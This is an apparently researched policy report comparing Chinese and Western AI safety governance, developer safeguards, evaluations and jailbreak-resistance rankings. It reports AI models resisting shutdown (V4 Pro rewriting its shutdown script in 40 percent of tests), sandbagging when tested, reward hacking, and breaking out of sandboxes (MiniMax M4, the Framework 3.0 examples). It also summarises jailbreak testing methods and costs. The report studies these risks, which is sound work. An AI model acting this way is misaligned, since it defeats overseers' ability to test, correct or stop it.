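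The network's most direct contact with companies so far has been a set of safety commitments, which it cannot enforce. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments through the AI Industry Alliance. These closely resembled the ones that developers from several countries had made at the Seoul summit that May. CnAISDA presented a slightly stronger version in July 2025, but DeepSeek did not back it. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

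### How loss of control entered the standards

Researchers have had a more visible influence on official documents. The most important drafting body is TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which works under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In March 2026 TC260 set up the AI safety working group chaired by Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory. His four deputies come from the national cyber emergency team, CAICT, a police research institute and a state centre for security testing. At the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Concordia AI has since joined the group.

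Concern about losing control of AI shows how a research concern can move through this system. The first version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, already mentioned AI becoming uncontrollable. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk given soon afterwards, the speaker said it remained to be seen whether such concerns would reach the final standards. The idea was still vague in Chinese, and Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of loss of control as applied to AI. The glossary started from the term's ordinary meaning and distinguished between a system that stops following rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to manage it.

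Version 2.0 of the framework, in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in a commentary on the regulator's website. In July 2026, Xi Jinping mentioned the loss of control of AI in a speech in Shanghai. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known reference to it as a risk specific to AI. She cautions that it isn't clear whether China's leaders mean the same thing by the term as alignment researchers do, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or reliance on domestic technology.

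TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, is much more specific and describes risks that an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic would recognise. These include models that take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. The framework gives three examples: models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, and a model that broke out of its test environment into a real system to get a better score. It also warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and that its progress could outrun human control.

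It is less clear that Chinese university research put them there. TC260 attributes the examples to industry reports and names no model or researcher. The first looks a lot like Palisade Research's 2025 tests of OpenAI models, and the last like the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Zhou's position makes it plausible that Chinese scientists persuaded the drafters to take the subject seriously, but the document's most vivid evidence seems to have come from American companies and nonprofits.

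Observers also disagree about how much academics influence Chinese policy in general. Singer and colleagues describe them as one of the main channels for policy ideas. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that academic debates have had limited effect and that the regulator prefers to work through TC260. Both can be right, since a professor whose articles have little effect may have a lot of influence as a committee member. Companies have seats on the committee too, which gives developers a chance to weaken requirements before they have to meet them. An industry representative told the South China Morning Post about heated arguments in standards meetings.

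### What the framework requires

Framework 3.0 isn't legally binding, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). That gives companies some reason to follow it, because few Chinese firms want to have to justify ignoring the Cyberspace Administration's guidance.

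Under the framework, companies should build safety into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, described a system of self-assessment by companies, checks by third parties and spot checks by regulators, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). If regulators checked for the behaviour that the framework describes, Alibaba could soon have to pass a laboratory's test for deception. But in the same report Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre, acknowledged that China still lacks regular professional testing of contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards, all of which are simpler to test than deception.

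Other Chinese rules bind companies but don't fill this gap. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* records that generative AI services have to register with the regulator, which publishes the list. The tests for registration deal mainly with content. Since April 2026, companies, universities and research institutes have also had to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they start, with a second review by experts for some high-risk projects. These reviews could bring academic findings into a company early in a project, but CAICT and another state institute are still writing the standards for how the committees should judge risk. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan said in an interview that Chinese rules for frontier AI depend mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government," and don't require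 regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults.

Legal scholars have proposed stronger requirements. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants developers of large general-purpose models to monitor and assess extreme risks throughout a model's life and to take technical measures against loss of control. Scholars at two universities have made their own proposals. None of these has become law, and two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that the time wasn't right for a single AI law. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can release.

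In the United States, by contrast, companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. Google DeepMind became the third to publish one in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar publication requirement and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

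These laws also have a large gap, because the company still decides what its framework contains. A developer can set a high threshold, stay below it and comply. The analysis of Google DeepMind's policy similarly criticizes the company's reliance on its own judgment. Even so, if METR or a university persuades Anthropic to write a method into its framework, California can punish Anthropic for ignoring it. If Shanghai AI Laboratory gets the same method into Framework 3.0, Alibaba can ignore it without breaking any law.

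That could change if TC260 turned parts of the framework into a standard that regulators used in their tests before launch. TC260 has done this with rules on content, taking 21 months to get from the first technical document to a standard in force. The standard left out the earlier reference to models that deceive people and copy themselves.

The working group's priorities for 2026 include agent safety and guardrails. TC260 has also published a 90-page report on agents that proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. The report mostly covers practical problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also discusses limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. If regulators enforced a standard that included a test for those abilities, Zhou's working group would have made it possible to block a launch over a failed safety test, which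 METR can't do in the United States. Even then, the approval process covers services offered to the public in China, so it might not stop a company from posting the same model's weights for anyone to download.

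## What Chinese developers do themselves

Chinese companies do more safety work than counts of research papers suggest. Much of it grew out of content safety, but since September 2026 several developers have also begun to publish tests for severe risks or to limit what their open-weight models can do.

### Alibaba's safety filter

In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a family of open-weight models that judge whether users' prompts and a chatbot's replies are harmful. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers do a similar job, but only for questions about weapons, and Anthropic keeps them private. Qwen3Guard covers a much wider range of content and works in 119 languages and dialects. It comes in three sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, so a small company can afford to run it.

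Most earlier filters sorted text into safe and unsafe. Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for content that is harmful only in some contexts or under some rules. A homework app for children can block controversial replies, while a research tool for journalists can let them through.

Alibaba's filter also sorts content by category. Violence includes making weapons, and non-violent crime includes hacking. The other categories are sexual content, personal data, self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics and copyright, with an extra one for prompts that attempt a jailbreak. No category covers a model that deceives its users or resists shutdown. Alibaba appears to have based the list on its long experience with content rules, then extended it to some kinds of dangerous misuse.

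Alibaba trained the models on 1.19 million labelled prompts and replies. To find the controversial ones, it trained two classifiers on different mixtures of safe and harmful examples, which made one strict and the other lenient. When the two disagreed about an example, Alibaba labelled it controversial. This is much cheaper than having people settle every borderline case, but the classifiers don't always disagree about the same examples that people would.

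The ordinary version classifies a complete text. If it checked a 1,000-token reply every 50 tokens, starting from the beginning each time, it would process 10,500 tokens. The streaming version processes and labels each token once, while the chatbot is writing, so it can stop a reply partway through.

To train the streaming version, Alibaba had to find the point at which a reply becomes harmful. It cut replies off at different places and had models continue them several times. If most of the continuations were harmful, and a second model judged the text so far to be harmful, Alibaba marked that point as the start of the harm. Anthropic had faced the same problem with its probe, because harmful replies can begin innocently.

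Alibaba reported that Qwen3Guard beat other open filters on average in English, Chinese and other languages, with slightly lower scores for the streaming version. The scores were F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful texts a filter catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A filter with a good F1 score can still raise many false alarms in real use. Suppose it catches 90 percent of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. On a test with 1,000 of each, its F1 score is 0.92. But if only one real prompt in a thousand is harmful, then out of a million prompts the filter will correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag almost 50,000. Anthropic published its refusal rate on real traffic for this reason, while Alibaba's scores come from test sets.

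Alibaba also used the filter to train a chatbot. Rewarding safety alone would teach the chatbot to refuse everything, so Alibaba penalised both unsafe answers and refusals, and scored all other answers on helpfulness. The training raised the share of safe answers from a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters from 47.5 to 86.5 percent, as judged by a large Qwen model, or from 64.7 to 98.1 percent, as judged by WildGuard, an American filter. Refusals fell from 12.9 to 5.3 percent.

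This is in-house research in the Western sense. Universities contributed indirectly, through public test data such as Peking University's BeaverTails. However, the model Alibaba trained this way was a small demonstration, and the company has said much less about how it trains its flagships. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Alibaba has since introduced new guardrails for its latest flagship and kept the weights of a more powerful version private. The guardrails may be a successor to Qwen3Guard or a separate system.

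### DeepSeek's tests of R1

DeepSeek published a detailed safety evaluation of R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after it released the model. It added the evaluation to its paper because the journal's reviewers had asked for more information about safety.

DeepSeek itself tested the safety of R1, using six public tests and 1,120 questions of its own about discrimination, crime, other harmful behaviour and ethics. It judged R1's built-in safety to be moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated R1 considerably higher with an external "risk control" system switched on. That system checks each conversation for listed keywords and passes suspicious conversations to another DeepSeek model for review.

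People who download R1 don't get the risk control system, so the better scores apply only to DeepSeek's own service. Without the system, R1 was much easier to jailbreak. DeepSeek acknowledged that users could also retrain the open weights to weaken the model's own protections.

The published tests dealt mainly with harmful content. They did not measure whether R1 could help someone carry out a biological attack or whether it would try to escape human control. The South China Morning Post reported that month, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had also tested its models for self-replication and cyberattacks. DeepSeek did not publish those results.

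### Removing knowledge of hacking

Tencent went further with Hy4, released on 4 November 2026. The company removed training data on writing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses), according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). A month earlier, Moonshot had limited its newest model's ability to attack computer systems. Thorbecke identifies that model as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

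Filtering training data suits open-weight models better than training them to refuse. A user can remove a model's refusals with fairly little retraining, but to undo a filter they have to supply the missing knowledge. Filtering held up well against such retraining in AE Studio's experiments. Hacking is a harder case than virology, though, because code and descriptions of security flaws are easy to find online. A model that is good at general programming may also work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering also makes the model less useful to defenders, since security teams use penetration testing to find weaknesses before criminals do.

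Tests of a model matter more than a developer's announcement that it filtered the training data, because the developer can still be wrong about what the model can do. Tencent (2026) promised to publish system cards along with the weights, and the one it published is 81 pages long. Thorbecke says Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent third-party tests of frontier risks in such a document. She doesn't name the evaluators, so it is unclear from her account whether a university or state laboratory took part.

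In the same announcement, Tencent advertised that Hy4 was moving into "the next stage" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The model had already optimised the systems used to train smaller models of the same design. This is an early form of the self-improvement that Framework 3.0 had warned about in September. The announcement stresses cybersecurity and biological safety, which are mainly about misuse by people.

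### An outside test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to test V4 Pro for severe risks. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings, and it paid a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the outcome. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results itself, and it named no university or state laboratory as a partner.

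These terms gave Concordia AI more freedom to publish than METR had at Anthropic. But METR saw internal data, while Concordia AI tested V4 Pro only through DeepSeek's API. Concordia AI could therefore learn how the model behaved, but nothing about how DeepSeek trained it or what the company's unreleased models could do.

Concordia AI compared V4 Pro with an earlier version and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the strongest open-weight and closed models in all five areas tested: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. The model could help a person find and exploit a security flaw, but it couldn't complete an attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and might help people troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

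V4 Pro's safeguards were a bigger problem than its abilities. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to its responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. Anyone who downloads and runs the weights doesn't have these guardrails unless they add their own.

The most striking result was that V4 Pro, without guardrails, rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40 percent of the relevant tests, compared with 12 percent with guardrails. However, Concordia AI often saw signs that the model recognised this test as a test, which might lead it to behave better than usual or to act as the tester seems to expect. The result is therefore good evidence that V4 Pro can interfere with a shutdown, but weaker evidence of how often it would do so in real use.

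Concordia AI also noticed that V4 Pro sometimes looked up the answers to its tests or exploited weaknesses in the test environment. This resembles reward hacking, which DeepSeek had been trying to reduce. An October edition of Concordia AI's newsletter covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing it in agents. DeepSeek would have good reason to work on this even if it had no interest in loss of control, because customers won't pay for an agent that fakes its work. V4 Pro's behaviour suggests that DeepSeek hadn't fully solved the problem in that version, which apparently dates from August.

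### DeepSeek's rules for releasing weights

A week after Concordia AI published its test results, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, a safety framework like those of the Western developers. A policy of this length, with a new committee to enforce it, probably took more than a week to prepare, so the test is unlikely to have prompted it.

DeepSeek now approves online services and open weights separately (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). For each area of risk, the company compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones. The table is based on *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026).

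| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | DeepSeek also analyses the risk against red lines and strictly applies safeguards, and its ethics committee approves |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | The analysis shows a sufficient margin below the red lines, DeepSeek records it internally, and the committee approves |

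All models proposed for open release must be tested without the guardrails of DeepSeek's online service. This is a sensible response to the weakness that DeepSeek found in R1 and Concordia AI found in V4 Pro. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can suspend the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

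The tiers are flawed because they move when other companies release stronger models. Suppose a DeepSeek model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability, the best open-weight model scores 55 and the leading closed model scores 80. DeepSeek's model is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot then releases open weights that score 65, the same DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs approval. For any single release, DeepSeek could fairly argue that its model adds little danger once people can download a better one. But if every company reasons this way, the abilities of open-weight models can keep rising without anyone deciding that the total risk is acceptable.

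The policy also assigns tiers by ability, whereas Concordia AI's worst findings were about behaviour and safeguards. In every area, V4 Pro scored below the strongest open-weight models and so would presumably be in L1, even though it rewrote its shutdown script. The policy includes tests of a model's tendencies and safeguards, but how well it addresses such problems will depend largely on how strictly DeepSeek applies those tests to L1 models.

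ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state laboratory, wrote with Concordia AI. This is better evidence that the laboratory's work reaches developers than there is so far for any of its training methods. DeepSeek borrowed the categories but devised its own tiers, so it is still unclear whether it would stop at the same point as the Shanghai researchers.

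The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It invites outside experts when it thinks it needs them. As at OpenAI, insiders judge the company's releases.

### Zhipu's staged release and ByteDance's department

Thorbecke reports that Zhipu carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages, and mentions no university or state laboratory taking part in the reviews. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems while it still controls who has the model. That benefit ends once everyone can get the weights, so it depends on what the developer learns before then and whether it would cancel the last stage.

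In August 2026, ByteDance reportedly created a department for AI data and safety at the same level as Seed, its model unit, and Douyin, its Chinese video app. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) reports that the department grew out of a data team from 2023 and that its work includes finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

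A department at this level could make it easier to adopt safety research, since developers have to apply filters such as Tencent's to the training data. But its reported duties are mostly to supply data, and its head's experience suggests an emphasis on content. Its name alone is weak evidence that ByteDance has expanded its frontier safety work, and its reported duties don't include the power to delay a release.

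### What happened to the companies' promises

Chinese developers had promised some of this work years earlier. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies from several countries agreed to define unacceptable levels of risk and say what they would do if a model reached them. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. The Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. None of the Chinese signatories had kept the promises by October 2025, and AI Frontiers found that companies elsewhere had an inconsistent record too.

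The domestic commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 put much less emphasis on red lines than the Seoul text did. Singer suggests that the government may have thought red lines too restrictive at a time when it wanted to show support for the AI industry. The commitments did include red-teaming, openness about what models can do and internal bodies responsible for safety. They were also more detailed than the Seoul text on protecting data and infrastructure, and had a specific line on open-source models.

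Singer also argues that the promises carried extra weight because CAICT and the AI Industry Alliance, which the industry ministry guides, were involved. The alliance had drawn up a voluntary pledge before, and its recommendations contributed to binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that sign such a document may reasonably expect parts of it to become regulation later.

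Signing safety commitments has been a poor guide to what the companies discussed here later do. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments or joined the expanded Chinese version in July 2025, yet its December 2026 policy, which sets levels of risk and a consequence for each, comes closer to meeting the Seoul commitments than any other company's work. Zhipu signed at Seoul, and its security reviews and staged release respond to the same concerns, but neither is a published threshold.

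### How much of this is compliance?

Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In his contribution to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he writes that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Developers told him that they followed the government's rules and already found them burdensome. The risk of losing control of AI was largely absent from their priorities, and people close to the regulators described safety mainly as security and control of information.

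His evidence is about a week of conversations with people he mostly doesn't name, but they include leaders of the laboratories. The view also fits much of what those companies had published by then. Qwen3Guard and the R1 evaluation both focus on the content that Chinese rules cover.

The autumn releases fit it less well. The binding Chinese rules for chatbots don't appear to have required Tencent to remove exploit code from its training data or DeepSeek to pay for a test of shutdown resistance. Most of these changes came after Graylin's visit and after 15 September, the cutoff for China Economic Review's count of 857 Chinese releases. He may have been right about these companies in July, even though they had begun to change by November.

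Companies can also prepare for rules before they exist. Framework 3.0 appeared in September, and Thorbecke reports that officials have since announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. Graylin mentions reports from July that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced models, which would threaten any company that releases its weights openly. A developer that wants to keep releasing them has a strong interest in showing that it can judge which weights are safe to release. DeepSeek's policy opens with a defence of open weights.

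DeepSeek's committee also looks like the product of the April 2026 rule on AI ethics committees. China's general rules on ethics review already required at least seven members, the same minimum as DeepSeek's. But DeepSeek's committee can block the release of a model's weights, which the April rule doesn't require. A company could comply with a committee that only reviews paperwork.

Some of the pressure may come from abroad. Graylin found that foreign customers provide a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue. DeepSeek's four areas of risk are almost the same as those in the European Union's code of practice, and "systemic risk" is the European term for the dangers of the most capable models. So DeepSeek may be preparing for European rules at least as much as for Chinese ones. The companies also answer to investors. Zhipu and MiniMax described their approach to safety in their stock-market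 listing documents, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* calls a new source of information about what developers do internally.

Several of the people Graylin spoke to instead blamed the lack of safety research on American chip controls, arguing that a laboratory short of computing power will cut back on testing first. They want more chips, so they have an interest in saying this, but the argument is plausible for work that needs a lot of computing power, such as OpenAI's monitoring. Filtering data, commissioning an outside test and delaying the release of weights need far less computing power, and those are the measures that Chinese developers adopted in 2026.

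Graylin's claim describes research more accurately than practice. Filtered training data, system cards, outside tests and staged releases were in use in the West before these companies adopted them. Qwen3Guard contains new technical work, and DeepSeek's work on reward hacking may too, but each also gives the company a product that sells better or passes the regulator's tests. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said that keeping recursive self-improvement safe will need international cooperation, but his company and its Chinese rivals have published little research on the subject.

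DeepSeek's first hard case will be a model that reaches L2 or L3. The company's reputation rests on giving away strong models. 刘 cautions that it remains to be seen whether developers will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

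## What developers in each system do: disclosure, safeguards and test results

Several outside groups have compared Chinese and Western developers, either by what the companies publish or by how their models behave under attack. Anthropic and OpenAI score higher than every Chinese developer on almost all of these measures. The other American companies do less well, and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, sometimes scores below its Chinese rivals. Most of the data predate the Chinese safety announcements of autumn 2026.

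### Published safety results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, has made the largest count of safety disclosures in China. It reviewed 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, looking for a published safety-test result it could match to each model. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun.

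China Economic Review reports that SemiAnalysis found such a result for 31 releases, or 3.6 percent. Only nine, or 1.1 percent of all releases, had one at or before launch; the other 22 results came out later. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases. For the remaining 13, the company had presumably published something about safety, but no result for that particular model.

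The percentage depends heavily on what counts as a release. The nine companies averaged 95 releases each, or about one every three weeks. At that rate, many were probably smaller or specialised versions of the same model. If a developer releases a model in eight sizes and publishes tests of only the largest, which is the most likely to be dangerous, it has covered just 12.5 percent of its releases.

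As a rough correction, suppose that only one release in ten was a major new model and that all 31 published results were for major models. The companies would then have published results for 31 of 86 major models, or 36 percent, and would have done so by launch for about 10 percent. That is ten times the headline figure, but most major models would still have no published result.

No one appears to have made the same count for Western developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind normally publish a system card with a major model, although Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came weeks late. But Western companies also release small variants, and a count that began in 2021 would include years when system cards were rare. The Western share is very likely higher than 3.6 percent, but it is unclear by how much.

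Western disclosure also appears patchy. FoxxeLabs' *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Exposes Critical Safety Reporting Gap*, a commentary on Stanford's figures, reports that only Claude Opus 4.5 consistently had results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks Stanford tracks. Those benchmarks cover subjects such as fairness, so they are a poor guide to testing for severe risks.

The Chinese record looks much better when counted by company instead of by release. The host of Cognitive Revolution says five out of ten companies publish safety evaluations. This doesn't contradict SemiAnalysis, because a company needs only one published evaluation to be counted.

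The gaps in Zhipu's disclosures for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, are typical. Zhipu published coding scores for the model but, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none for its hacking ability, its safeguards or its resistance to attackers who try to take over an AI agent. Zhipu may have run such tests privately.

Disclosure has improved since SemiAnalysis stopped counting, with Tencent's system card and the outside test of DeepSeek V4 Pro. MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model and planned to offer them separately to a limited set of Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times. MiniMax also disclosed that M4 had shown it could break out of its sandbox and attack the company's own systems, which MiniMax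 then strengthened. This admission is more embarrassing than those Chinese developers used to make, though it also advertises how capable the model is.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) applies one set of criteria to developers in both systems. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, used public documents and a survey of the companies to collect evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, which runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

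| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | US | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | F | D+ |
| Zhipu | China | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | F | D |
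| xAI | US | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | D- |

"Risk assessment" covers testing by the company and by outsiders. "Existential safety" comes closest to measuring research. Its four indicators are a company's technical safety research, its support for outside research, its strategy for existential risks, and its monitoring and control of its own models. The experts graded each area as a whole, so no company has a separate grade for research.

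All three Chinese companies fail in existential safety, as do Meta, xAI and Mistral. The experts were asking whether anyone has a credible plan for controlling much stronger AI. Even Anthropic gets only a D+, despite publishing a lot of useful research. The experts called Anthropic's constitutional classifiers a constructive attempt but judged the industry's efforts inadequate overall, partly because detecting a dangerous model doesn't make it safe.

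A Western company with a published safety framework may still lack anyone who can enforce it against the chief executive. The index's experts want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a launch without senior executives' agreement. They also found that xAI had thresholds but no procedure connecting them to deployment decisions.

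Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek had no published framework when the institute collected its evidence. The experts thought the companies' grades largely reflected Chinese regulation, and described leaving everything to the government as "complete passivity". They credited Zhipu with being more open than its Chinese peers, and Alibaba with better benchmark results than they had expected. DeepSeek's F for safety frameworks is out of date because of its December policy, though that policy might not earn a good grade.

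The index has several weaknesses as a measure of practice. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing looks much like one that doesn't test. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu answered the survey, and answering it counts towards the grade. So does endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which reflects a company's opinions more than its conduct. Each expert chose how to weight the evidence and kept their individual grades confidential, so Zhipu's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba isn't evidence that its practices are better.

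The institute isn't neutral either. It has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and several of the experts share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This probably makes the grades harsh for every company. It is less clear that these views would favour one country over another, and one of the seven experts, Yi Zeng, runs an AI safety institute in Beijing.

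Grades have mostly fallen since the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to November 2025. Of the eight companies in both editions, OpenAI, Zhipu, xAI and DeepSeek have dropped a grade or more, and only Meta has gone up. Two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, may explain some of the fall. But the experts also objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

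### Concordia AI's monitor

Testers have to attack a model to find out whether it will help someone build a weapon, because grades for policies and disclosure don't show this. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests Chinese and foreign models this way. Version 2.0, from July 2026, plots 47 models by their dangerous abilities and their safety across cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control.

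Chinese researchers often discuss such charts in terms of a "45-degree line". Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory introduced the idea in 2024, arguing that safety should rise as fast as ability. For example, a model that scores 40 for both ability and safety is on the line. If its successor scores 70 for ability and 50 for safety, it is below the line, even though its safeguards have improved. In July 2026, the host of The Cognitive Revolution found Chinese models visibly below the line and found little disagreement about this in China.

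Concordia AI's earlier report on the platform, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, includes a test of models against 31 kinds of jailbreak. On a scale where higher is safer, 40 percent of the models scored above 80 and 20 percent scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80, so models from Google, xAI and the Chinese companies fell short at least some of the time.

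The same report found that most models did poorly on honesty. Only four scored above 80 on the MASK test, and 30 percent scored below 50. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning sign of loss of control, since a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or actions. Refusal rates had barely improved over the year.

In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that risk scores had risen severalfold. Its platform measures dangerous abilities as well as safeguards, so scores can rise when models become more capable, even if safeguards haven't got worse.

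V4 Pro's two versions show a similar pattern within one company. Concordia AI found the August version much safer than the April version. For instance, it was more likely to refuse to persuade people on harmful topics, though it still did clearly worse in this area than the other developers' models.

### The price of a jailbreak

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures safeguards by estimating how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The team broke known jailbreaks into parts, built a tool that recombines the parts automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models under the same conditions.

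| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Above $14,000; none found |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Above $14,000; none found |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below $300 |
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | $58 for an attack that worked in every subject; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

All four models are American, so the table provides no direct evidence about China. It shows that two of the leading American developers, Google and xAI, had safeguards that an amateur could afford to break. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a known defence that other developers already use in their products. Google and xAI could therefore have done better without waiting for new research.

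The dollar figures assume an attacker who makes fairly little effort and relies on FAR.AI's tool. A skilled attacker found many more jailbreaks, about ten times as many for some models. The results for Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol also don't rule out a cheap jailbreak of a kind that FAR.AI didn't try. FAR.AI had previously tested the filters of Anthropic, which shared first place, but favouritism would be difficult because FAR.AI used the same tool to attack every model.

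Adam Gleave of FAR.AI gave the host of the Cognitive Revolution a ranking that puts OpenAI and Anthropic first, Gemini and Grok next, and Chinese models last. This is an expert's summary of his experience, which is weaker evidence than a published comparison under identical conditions.

F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, also tested models from both countries, but its lowest-scoring models ranked in a different order. Its *adversarial tales* (2026) gives Claude Sonnet 5 a security score of 93.08 for July 2026, GLM-5.2 a score of 46.58 and Grok 4.3 only 16.25. A security company has an interest in alarming results, but that wouldn't explain why an American model came last. F5 Labs tested Grok 4.3 and FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5, so xAI may have changed its safeguards between the two versions, but the newer one was still easy to break.

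More recent results suggest that Google is still behind OpenAI. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single attack gets past a model's safeguards against misuse. In November 2026, the rate for chemical weapons was 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9 and 6.2 percent.

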